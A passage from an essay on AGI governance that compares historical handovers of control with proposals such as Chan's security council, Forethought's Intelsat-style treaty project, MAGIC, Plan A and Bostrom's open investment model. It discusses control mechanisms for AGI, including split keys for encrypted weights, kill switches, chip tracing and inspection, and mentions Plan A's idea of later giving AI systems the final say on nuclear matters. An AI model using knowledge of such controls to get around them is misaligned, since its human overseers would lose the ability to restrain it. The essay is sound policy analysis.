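The transfer replaced one government Indians had not chosen with another, since only British voters elected Parliament. In 1917 Britain promised India gradual progress towards "responsible government" but gave no date. In February 1947, exhausted by war and no longer able to contain the independence movement, it finally set a date of June 1948, which it later brought forward to 15 August 1947. Partition into India and Pakistan set off violence that killed between several hundred thousand and two million people. India first held a general election in which every adult could vote in 1951–52, 178 years after the Regulating Act, and Pakistan did so in 1970.

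The British state had strong reasons to take India from the East India Company but, for a long time, little reason to give Indians control. A plan that puts a government in charge of AGI as an intermediate stage needs to address the same problem, because a government would be a stronger obstacle than a company to handing control to a more legitimate body.

### Atomic energy

The US Army built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and kept running the plants after the war. A bill introduced in October 1945 would have let serving officers run the agency that replaced the project. Scientists from the project lobbied against the bill, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 a commission of five civilians took over the plants, the uranium and the bombs.

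The Army handed its atomic weapons program to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission because the president commanded the Army and Congress paid for it. The Army kept a liaison committee that could challenge the commission's plans on military matters, and over the next two decades presidents returned the bombs to military custody.

The same act broke a promise to Britain. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that full atomic cooperation between their countries would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it. They kept the agreement secret, and Congress didn't know about it when it banned the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. If a company makes private promises about AGI to other countries, an elected government that takes over could likewise ignore them.

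Putting atomic energy under international control proved much harder. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working, and Baruch gave no date for that.

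The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspection settled later, the reverse of Baruch's plan. His plan would have required the Soviets to open their country and give up their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Americans, under the Soviet proposal, would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

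Baruch's plan did better than most on the five conditions for transitional control because it named a successor and provided for inspectors and penalties. But the enforcer would have existed only after the handover, so it could not have made the United States complete the process. Even a better plan might have failed, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, which ended the American monopoly without any transfer.

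### Why control ended

| Holder | Promised end | Actual end | Who enforced it | What the holder kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through Comsat | 1 January 1970, as an aim | 12 February 1973 | Nobody, though the network needed its other members | Up to 40% of votes; a six-year management contract |
| US Commerce Department, over internet names | 30 September 2000, if ICANN was stable | 1 October 2016 | Nobody; the contract lapsed | Jurisdiction over ICANN; an agreement about .com |
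| East India Company | None, but a charter that needed renewal | August 1858 | Parliament | Dividends until 1874 |
| British Crown, in India | None until 1947, then June 1948 | 15 August 1947 | The independence movement, with Britain weakened by war | No power to govern |
| US Army | None until the act of 1946 | 1 January 1947 | Congress and the president | A liaison committee and, later, custody of the bombs |
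| United States, under the Baruch Plan | Once controls were working | No handover | Nobody | Its bombs |

The quickest transfer was from the Army, which was already subordinate to Congress and could not refuse it. The East India Company was harder to remove because it had about 200,000 soldiers early in the nineteenth century, more than Britain's army had in peacetime. But its directors and shareholders lived in London, within reach of Parliament and the courts. These cases are a reason to set a company's obligations by statute while the legislature can still enforce them.

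Nobody could have forced the United States to give up control of Intelsat or the internet's root zone. It did so because both systems are worth little unless other people use them, and because it found the successor acceptable. Both reasons would matter little to a company that expected AGI to make it independent of customers, allies and suppliers.

Deadlines worked best when control would end unless someone acted to extend it. ICANN's contract lapsed despite strong opposition in Congress, and Parliament gained more power over the East India Company whenever the company's charter came up for renewal. Under Intelsat's interim terms, control continued by default, so delay kept Comsat in place. An AGI operating licence that expires unless a public body renews it would follow the more successful pattern. The evidence for that pattern is thin, though, because NTIA could have extended the ICANN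 contract and chose not to.

These four histories can't show how often temporary control ends. People remember these arrangements as temporary partly because they ended. A fair count would also include the emergency powers and interim governments that became permanent.

AGI also differs from all of these technologies, mostly in ways that make a handover harder. The first difference is that the handover may have to happen faster. Intelsat's interim period lasted eight and a half years, and the United States took two and a half years to give up oversight of the root zone after deciding to do so. Chan's Onus might have a lead of only a few months, so even the seventeen months between Hiroshima and civilian control of atomic energy could be too long.

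AGI is also easy to copy. The Army could not keep the uranium plants at Oak Ridge after handing them over. The root zone file is easy to copy, but a private copy is useless unless the rest of the internet uses it. A company that handed over an AGI could keep a working copy of the weights, so its successor would have to verify that none remained or control the computers needed to run them.

The most serious difference is that AGI might help its holder resist whoever is supposed to enforce the handover. The atomic bomb, unlike a communications satellite or a list of domain names, could help the United States resist other governments, and no outside body was able to make the country give it up.

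Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and the Netherlands makes machines essential to producing them. Those countries could make their supplies conditional on a handover, much as Intelsat's members could withhold their ground stations. They would have to do so early, because their leverage falls once whoever controls the AGI has enough chips or can make their own.

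## Bodies proposed to take control

The most detailed design for a body to control AGI would give nine rich democracies two-thirds of the votes, and the United States alone more than half. Designs that can better claim to represent everyone seldom include a voting rule or give the United States and China much reason to join. Most of these bodies would build their own AGI or supervise the companies, and few would take over a finished AGI from a company like Onus. Governments would therefore have to set them up before anyone builds AGI.

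### The AGI security council

In *Alignment is not enough*, Chan sketches a plan for a council of powerful states to take control of the AGI. The council would include the United States and China if they will join, and every member would have to approve each use of the AGI. Chan expects cancer research to win approval more easily than military uses. To enforce the rule, he suggests keeping the AGI on very secure servers and giving each member part of a secret key.

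The council would draw its authority from its member states. Chan thinks this already makes it more legitimate than Onus, though he concedes that governments often act abroad in ways their citizens do not want. He should also concede that a government without a democratic mandate cannot give one to the council, and that people in countries outside the council would have no representative.

Splitting a key is ordinary cryptography. The council would first encrypt the model weights, turning them into nonsense that only the key can reverse. Suppose the key is 7,392 (a real one would be far longer) and the council has three members. Two of them receive random four-digit numbers, say 5,118 and 8,860. The third receives 3,414, which makes the total end in 7,392:

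- 5,118 + 8,860 + 3,414 = 17,392

Two members who pool their numbers still learn nothing, because the missing number could be anything and so could the key.

With this method, one lost number would make the AGI permanently unusable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold method in 1979 that avoids this. If the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it, the council could choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can work out the line from their points and find the 7, but one member can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of ten members, the council would use a curve that takes ten points to determine.

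A split key protects the weights only in storage. To run the AGI, a computer has to unlock them, and whoever controls that computer could copy them or run an unapproved task. The council would have to guard the machines and inspect the work as well as vote on it. It would also have to generate the key itself, since Onus would otherwise know it, and find some way to verify that Onus had kept no spare copy of the weights.

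### What unanimity costs

Suppose a proposed use really is good, and each member independently approves it with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them approve falls quickly as the council grows:

- five members: 0.9⁵ = 0.59
- fifteen members: 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21

Unanimity also stops bad uses, which is its advantage. Suppose each member approves a harmful use with probability 0.3, perhaps because some would gain from it. The table compares unanimity with a rule requiring approval from at least two-thirds of the members.

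| Who must approve | Good use passes | Harmful use passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 members | 59% | 0.2% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |
| All 15 members | 21% | Almost never |
| Any 10 of 15 | 99.8% | 0.4% |

The larger council does better on both counts under the two-thirds rule, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Under unanimity, each new member makes it harder to do anything. The UN Security Council limits this problem by giving only five of its fifteen members a veto. On the same assumptions, the Security Council would approve a good use about 59% of the time.

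Allied states vote together rather than independently, so a harmful use is more likely to pass under a threshold than the table suggests. A member with a veto may also be tempted to block a use it has nothing against until the others grant it something else. Leaving an AGI idle is also not a safe default if someone else is about to have one. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a blog post on pooling AI development, Miles Brundage describes a danger specific to AI, which is that a member with a secret project of its own could use its vote to stall everyone else while it catches up.

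### Forethought's Intelsat-style project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat, with nine founding countries. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Taiwan is even more important, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy in.

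| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members, including companies | 23% |

Members would agree not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut countries not in good standing out of all trade related to AI.

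The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. This would largely avoid having to transfer a finished system, because Onus would become a contractor before it had built one. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

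Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and the weights would stay encrypted unless six of the nine founders agreed to unlock them. Forethought wants these safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. They could matter more than the votes, since even New Zealand could shut the project down. The United States might well reject that arrangement. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips, but an American government that broke the treaty would still have at least half of them.

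### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block any of them by itself.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. They include choosing the company, limiting what values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of them, because everyone else's 48% falls short of two-thirds. It could not pass one alone:

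- It would need another 66.7 − 52 = 14.7 points.
- The other eight founders hold 15, so if all of them agreed, the motion would pass by a third of a point.
- If one founder with an average stake of 1.9 points refused, the United States would need votes from later members.
- Any four founders could block the motion, since only five would be left to support it.

These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but shares owned by companies would have none, and it is unclear from the design whether the reserved 10% would have any. The fewer shares that vote, the larger the American share of the vote. If only 78 points of equity carried votes, the United States would have exactly two-thirds of the vote (52 ÷ 78). If companies bought all 23 points on sale and the reserved shares had no votes, it would have 78% (52 ÷ 67).

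Only the founders' rule would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule. As the draft is worded, the United States could even amend the treaty by itself. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought clearly intends an American vote of 52%. The other founders could correct it by fixing the American vote at 52% regardless of who buys the remaining shares, or by capping the American vote, as Intelsat's permanent treaty did.

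### Why the votes are fixed and weighted

If each country had one vote, a New Zealander would have about 65 times as much voting power as an American. Forethought considers this arbitrary and undemocratic, and expects the United States to refuse it. Giving each person one vote might let a country outvote everyone else after AGI by multiplying its population very quickly, for instance with digital citizens. Fixing each country's voting weight in advance would remove the incentive to do this, but Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights become less fair as real populations change.

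Forethought gives three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. The most persuasive is that the United States would probably go ahead alone rather than give up as much power as a global body would require.

Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from escaping rule by one person. Going from one person to a hundred million increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. The tenfold figure is right, since the nine founders have roughly 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. But the argument concerns how varied a body's moral views are likely to be. Someone who thinks people have an equal right to a say would object that the founders leave out more than seven billion people.

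The last reason is that wider membership might bring in more support for authoritarian rule. In a survey across 24 countries, 64% of people thought government by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This is weak evidence about an international body, because respondents were asked about their own countries, and the governments sending delegates might not share their citizens' views.

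### The objections of countries left out

Forethought's list of founders leaves out dictatorships and also many democracies, including India, Brazil, South Africa and France. Forethought calls the list "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

A country in good standing would get little. If every country qualified and the founders took none of the reserved equity, India, with 1.45 billion people, would hold about 1% of the project. India would pay nothing for this share, whereas the United States would have to invest in proportion to its 52%. But India would have to accept a limit on its own research, which a foreign majority could change.

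*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar imbalance in existing arrangements, where only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects to the dominance of technologically advanced countries and recommends transparent procedures like those the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses to settle disputes. However, one powerful member can disable a fair procedure. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

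China could buy shares and votes in Forethought's project, but could never win a vote the United States opposed. It would have to stop its own frontier training or lose access to AI trade. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if others insist a race is under way. They also criticise earlier American plans for assuming that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly. Forethought's promises to outsiders address this danger but raise the same commitment problem as a handover pledge from Onus.

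### A single laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Any country could join, but only a small, vetted group of researchers would work on the most capable systems. Their laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse large training runs outside the institution and would restrict exports of advanced chips. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

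MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best then available and try to rebuild them in ways that researchers could understand. It would make them more capable only after proving them safe, and would distribute discoveries and profits among its members. The proposal includes no procedure for acquiring an AGI that already exists, and would have made it illegal for Onus to build one.

A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI systems. But Hausenloy and colleagues include no voting rule and set political feasibility aside. Until members agreed on a voting rule, power would probably go to the countries that supplied the chips and guarded the laboratory. The proposal's secrecy rules would also make it hard for the public to tell whether anyone was overseeing the laboratory.

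Such proposals date quickly, as the limit on outside training shows. In October 2023, MAGIC suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which was expected to fall as algorithms improved. Forethought's draft, written just over two years later, sets a limit a thousand times higher.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* builds on MAGIC by proposing a body that would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites. The body would initially make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which France, West Germany and four neighbours founded soon after the Second World War. The Community's nine-member authority could bind those governments by majority vote, so former enemies have accepted such an arrangement for an important industry. But control of coal and steel did not give whoever held it a chance to dominate the other members.

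### What people mean by a CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that none of them would buy alone. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase "CERN for AI". They include plans for a safety institute, a European competitor to American companies, and a joint project to build the most powerful models, which is the only one of these that would be a successor to Onus.

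The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a joint facility that would do all frontier training and a separate agency that would monitor everyone else. Countries could import large numbers of chips only if they accepted the agency's rules. Separating the laboratory from its inspector is sensible, because an organisation that wants to build AGI has a motive to excuse the risks it takes.

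Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, explains better than most how companies might hand their work over. He would have a growing group of companies and countries pool it in stages:

1. They would design and build chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by states.
2. They would share safety research, test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. They would combine their computing power, engineers and trade secrets to develop AI beyond human ability.
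4. They would distribute the benefits, mostly through weaker or closely supervised versions of the system.

Companies would secure their trade secrets before sharing them, because sharing them first would make them easier to steal. This order also means companies would cooperate on less sensitive work before giving up what makes them valuable. But they could stop after the second stage, having gained better security and kept their independence.

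Brundage wants the project to answer to all of humanity and thinks many people can share power over a system even if it is in one place. Governments and the public would help decide how the AI behaves and how much risk to take, and decisions with higher stakes would need approval from more people. Randomly chosen people with no company or country to favour would make some of the decisions. He does not settle which decisions need consensus, how the project would make money or whether it should do military work, and he concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy.

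The European version has the most official support and is the least likely to take control of AGI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory in which a board of member states would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work served the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The first members would be European Union countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which is less than Anthropic alone has committed to pay in a single year.

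MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that the European Frontier AI initiative is planning a non-profit laboratory. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) supports a single European centre but warns against diluting CERN's independence and stability. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries outside the leading group, or "bridge powers", catch up by sharing data, early training and research.

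In *The Moonshot*, Leicht doubts that such countries are set up to compete at the frontier, where even rich companies are struggling. If he is right, such a laboratory could give its members some independence and bargaining power, but it would have no control over an AGI that Onus built first. If it caught up, it would be one more competitor in the race.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* concludes that the kinds of joint laboratory governments might fund would do little for safety, and that one that helped would require rival companies to merge. It recommends a treaty with firm limits first, then an international inspectorate. An inspectorate would need far less power than a joint laboratory, but it would leave the companies in control of everything the treaty did not forbid.

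### A bargain between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan, *AI 2040* or Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. It proposes a central institution that would supervise AI companies without owning them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, of which they could expect to find about 98.5%. The chips would go to data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would still train and sell models there, under a limit on the models' ability that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant people and spend years using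 those systems to work on alignment.

Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote. Once everyone was confident that the AI systems were aligned, the systems would take over the final say on matters such as nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. Plan A would therefore replace company control with supervision by two governments, only one of which is democratically elected, and later give part of that control to AI.

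*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the plan explains in detail how each side could inspect or destroy the other's computers, but not how they would settle a disagreement. In one example, regulators forbid a training method because most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. A contributor to the plan replied that the group had deliberately left the structure loose and would welcome a better one. He also argued that transparency, combined with each side's ability to destroy the other's computers, would improve on the present even if countries had to settle everything else case by case. His argument is plausible, but a government would want to know the rules before deciding whether to let its rival disable its economy.

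Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the people who wrote the plan give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

### A world government or a world assembly

Chan would ideally like a global, liberal and democratic government to take control of AGI, with checks on its power and perhaps advice from scientists and ethicists. He doubts that everyone in the world could vote on who should control AGI, or that such a vote would be wise today, and would accept deliberation between democratic representatives and experts instead.

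*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) proposes a global agency as the main controller of a single AGI. The agency would be supported by the United Nations, the IEEE (a professional body for engineers) and a coalition of governments and companies. Bullock includes mechanisms for democratic accountability but lists their limits among ten challenges, along with unfair representation and the centralisation of power.

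A citizens' assembly could represent the world without a world election. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly used a lottery weighted by population to help choose 100 people from around the world. These members discussed the climate crisis for several weeks and presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow, but no government had to act on it. If a similar lottery chose 1,000 people to govern AGI, about 175 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 42 American, and there would be a roughly even chance that none came from New Zealand.

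A global citizens' assembly chosen by lot would treat people as equals more convincingly than any of the other bodies, since everyone would have about the same chance of a seat. But the public could not vote its members out, and the members would depend heavily on the experts who briefed them. Members from dictatorships might be afraid to speak freely. The assembly would also need someone with authority to carry out its decisions, as Ireland's assembly on abortion did.

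A citizens' assembly could have a narrower role. A council could give it one key share and require that share for irreversible decisions, such as releasing the weights, while governments held the other shares and handled everything else. The assembly could then block the most dangerous steps without having to run a laboratory.

### Comparing the proposals

| Body | Mandate | Feasibility | Speed | Safety | Who might capture it |
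|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI security council | Only what its member states can lend | Needs the US and China to agree | Slow, since anyone can stall | Good if no rival has AGI | Any member, through its veto |
| Forethought's project | Mostly from nine democracies | Better, because the US keeps most power | Fast on ordinary matters | A lead gives time to slow down | The US government |
| MAGIC | Open to all states, but no voting rule | Poor | Slow to set up | Strictest limits on development | Its host, staff or main funders |
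| Brundage's CERN for AI | Governments and some public input | Needs competitors to merge | Gradual | Pools expertise and checking | The largest companies |
| Plan A | Two governments, one of them elected | 3–15%, by its authors' estimate | One or two years to prepare inspections | Slow progress under inspection | The two governments together |
| World assembly | Strongest in principle | Worst | Slowest | Depends on who runs the system | Expert advisers and operators |

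A more representative body is harder to create partly because it would give the United States a smaller share of the votes. That share would be 52% in Forethought's project, about 4% if every person in the world counted equally, and about 0.5% if each UN member had one vote. The United States has most of the leading companies, so it can refuse either of the more representative arrangements and continue alone. More members also mean longer negotiations and more people who might leak secrets.

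Wider membership can still make a body safer. A ban on outside training works better when fewer countries are outside the body, and a country with a stake in the project has less reason to steal its models or sabotage it. MAGIC separates membership from access to the laboratory to keep these advantages without letting every member see the research.

Governments may choose none of these designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) says AI may end up under many overlapping institutions, partly because countries do not agree on its risks as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if plans for an international monopoly fail for the same reasons the Baruch Plan did. These arrangements would be easier to start but would not give anyone outside Onus the power to switch off its AGI.

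### What an interim successor gains and loses

Forethought's treaty would be explicitly temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived. Making the treaty temporary may make it easier to agree on an unfair distribution of votes, since countries with small shares could hope for better terms later. It also gives members a chance to correct the fixed voting weights and to design permanent institutions with AI's help.

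The draft sets a deadline but has no provision for members missing it. Replacing the terms would presumably count as a major decision, which the United States could block. If the old terms then stayed in force, as Intelsat's did, delay would favour the country with the most votes. A better treaty would change the default, for example by reducing the American share of votes at the deadline unless members had agreed on something else.

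A member could lose votes without losing profits. The project might cost more than $1 trillion, and countries would be reluctant to invest that much if they expected to lose everything after five years. The treaty could let them keep their equity for decades while their votes expired.

Five years could also be too long. In Forethought's world-government scenario, the project could take over well before the deadline. By then, the interim members would have decided what values the system had and which uses to allow. Forethought wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but its draft doesn't forbid irreversible ones. The treaty could require the interim body to stop short of superintelligence until a permanent body existed, though the pause would be dangerous if a rival outside the project kept going.

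## The case against a handover

Some opponents of a handover think companies should keep control of AGI under public rules, some think no single body should ever control it, and some think nobody should build it. These groups reject different steps of Chan's argument, so a reply to one seldom answers the others.

| Position | Premise it denies | What should happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep control, with wide ownership | Premise 2, that these decisions need a mandate from everyone they bind | People and governments everywhere can buy shares, and the host government sets the rules |
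| Several developers | Premise 1, that whoever controls AGI decides for everyone | Rival developers limit each other's power |
| No AGI without consent | Premise 5, that an interim holder could hand AGI over | Development stops until the public has decided whether it wants AGI |

People who hold the last view also reject Chan's assumption that somebody will build AGI and somebody must therefore control it.

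### Open global investment

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for leaving AGI with companies. He prefers an open global investment model to a national project. Under this model, one or more companies would build AGI, people and governments anywhere could buy their shares, and each company's host government would set safety rules. He thinks the present situation already roughly fits it, so supporting the model mostly means opposing nationalisation.

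He illustrates it with an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, which has three classes of stock that all pay a share of the profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and Class C shares carry 1,000, and the company might sell both only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could also invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% per country.

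Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be spread widely, but they show how little a large investment might buy. Suppose Class C made up 2% of the shares and Class A the other 98%:

- Class C votes: 2 × 1,000 = 2,000
- Class A votes: 98 × 1 = 98
- Class C's share of the vote: 2,000 ÷ 2,098 = 95%

If China owned 20% of the company in Class A shares, it would have just under 1% of the vote.

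The US government could still block unsafe products, stop the development of more advanced models until the company met government standards, and vet staff to prevent spying. It would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Since a government can break such a promise, Bostrom suggests ways to deter it from doing so. Treaties could protect foreign investors, and the company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Engineers could also design the American data centres to run only while enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down.

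In the single-company version, the government would help AGI Corp get far ahead, perhaps by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy up rivals without antitrust trouble. The version with several companies omits these measures, which makes it close to what exists now. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

### Why Bostrom prefers it

Bostrom names a dozen aims for governing AGI, including legitimacy, safety and national security, and argues that no structure can fully achieve all of them. He therefore treats a democratic mandate as one advantage an arrangement might have, whereas Chan treats it as a requirement. Because Bostrom doesn't require a mandate, he can ask which imperfect arrangement people could set up in time.

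Courts and investors have long experience with property law but none with a treaty organisation for AGI. AGI Corp could start without a treaty and raise money from private investors. Politicians and rich people who owned shares would have a personal reason to resist a seizure of the company, and a rival country that owned part of it would have something to lose by sabotaging it. The company and the government could also restrain each other, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's approval.

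The argument from property law is weaker than it looks, because courts have tested that law on companies much weaker than the state. If AGI let a company ignore a judge, its shareholders' rights would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the system. Foreign investors also have reason to doubt American promises after a year in which the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days and the president talked about taking stakes in AI companies. Bostrom has pointed out that foreigners still buy American bonds, which suggests they expect the United States to keep its financial commitments. But the government would gain little by defaulting on its bonds and might gain enormous power by seizing an AGI.

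Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy shares in AGI Corp would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. The US government could stop the company from selling its best systems abroad, and dividends would be poor compensation for falling behind militarily.

### Unequal wealth and the pull of profit

Poor people would have almost no influence over AGI Corp as individuals, though poor people outside the United States would have none over an American state project either. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to vote the shares.

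Bostrom also argues that in the most extreme futures a tiny share would be plenty. Someone who owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them would be giving away one galaxy. A galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, so each of the world's eight billion people would get about twelve stars. But he doubts that anyone should count on this. Donors may change, and people who care about their rank would still want more than their neighbours. The argument is also about wealth, so it does not help someone who objects that she had no say.

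Under the model, founders and early investors would also make a fortune, even though some people think they put everyone at risk. Bostrom has replied that society should be slow to confiscate the gains of people who followed the rules at the time. Governments could still tax those gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, though rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation. This is a fair answer about the money, but the founders would still keep all their votes.

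Profit would still influence what AGI Corp did. Bostrom hopes that shareholders would restrain a company whose products might hurt them, but acknowledges that if one company refuses to build something harmful, another may build it instead. The restraint would therefore have to come mostly from government, and he has no objection to strict rules. But one of the model's attractions is that the companies might support it, and they would be less likely to accept rules strict enough to counter the profit motive.

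He also thinks foreign governments could sue if a public benefit corporation neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, they could sue only if they owned enough of its stock.

Speed is a bigger problem for wide share ownership. If fast progress left the important decisions to a few people, as Bostrom expects, shareholders would react even more slowly than regulators, because they usually vote once a year. Wide ownership would then spread the profits, but those few people would probably keep control.

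### How temporary the model is

Bostrom intends the model mainly for "an intermediate stage of development" between now and full-fledged superintelligence. He thinks people may have to rethink governance fundamentally after that, perhaps with advice from superintelligent systems. So he does not defend permanent company control, which puts him closer to Chan than the word "investment" suggests. Unlike Chan, he sees no need to choose a successor now. He gives no date or procedure for the change, so his model fails most of the five conditions for transitional control.

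He sees the model's influence on whatever comes next as an advantage, because more people and countries would start with a share. But that influence could also make a later handover harder. Every measure that protects AGI Corp from nationalisation, including the treaties and the foreign data centres, would also protect it from a more legitimate successor. Millions of shareholders would have a reason to oppose the transfer. Compensation would also be larger, because a government's promise never to take the company would strengthen investors' claim to full payment.

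AGI Corp could avoid part of this problem by selling shares whose votes expire on a fixed date but whose dividends continue. Investors would know the terms when they bought, and a successor could take control without buying out their share of the profits. Bostrom does not propose this, but it is compatible with the rest of his model.

### Several developers instead of one body

A single successor body could do great damage if the wrong people took it over. If it ran the only AGI, nobody outside would have a comparable system to expose its mistakes or resist its orders. When several developers have AGI, each can test the others' claims, and customers who distrust one can use another. Supporters of having several developers deny premise 1, because a developer with capable rivals cannot settle everyone's future by itself.

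The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make part of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose policies that confine advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because these create single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw affects all of them. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. They also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, which would leave time for lawmakers and rivals to respond.

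Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the options more directly in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), which Forethought published. They considered three questions:

- **Racing.** Merging the Western projects would stop them from racing each other, but it might alarm China and intensify that race.
- **Security.** A government could protect one project more easily, but spies would try harder to break into it.
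- **Concentration of power.** They thought a single project was clearly worse, because no other Western project could check it and outsiders would probably get less access to advanced AI.

They called the overall answer very unclear but tentatively guessed that merging would be bad. Forethought later designed an international project with nine founding countries and kill switches in each, which seems to be an attempt to have a single project that no single party controls.

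A handover to an international body would not reassure everyone who dislikes company control. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reported nine online polls of his followers in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In each, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to control by a single group, whether a company, a government or a multinational body. His followers are not representative of the public, so the polls are weak evidence of what most people want.

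The protection that rival developers provide depends on the danger. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of coming under the control of people who would abuse its AGI, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. These numbers are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that these risks are independent across developers.

| Danger | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
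| Abusers control most of the developers | 20% | 6% |
| At least one developer causes a catastrophe | 2% | 10% |

Having five developers makes tyranny less likely, because abusers would have to capture at least three of them, but it makes accidents more likely, because a single careless developer can cause one. The case for several developers is therefore stronger for someone who fears a dictatorship more than an engineered pandemic.

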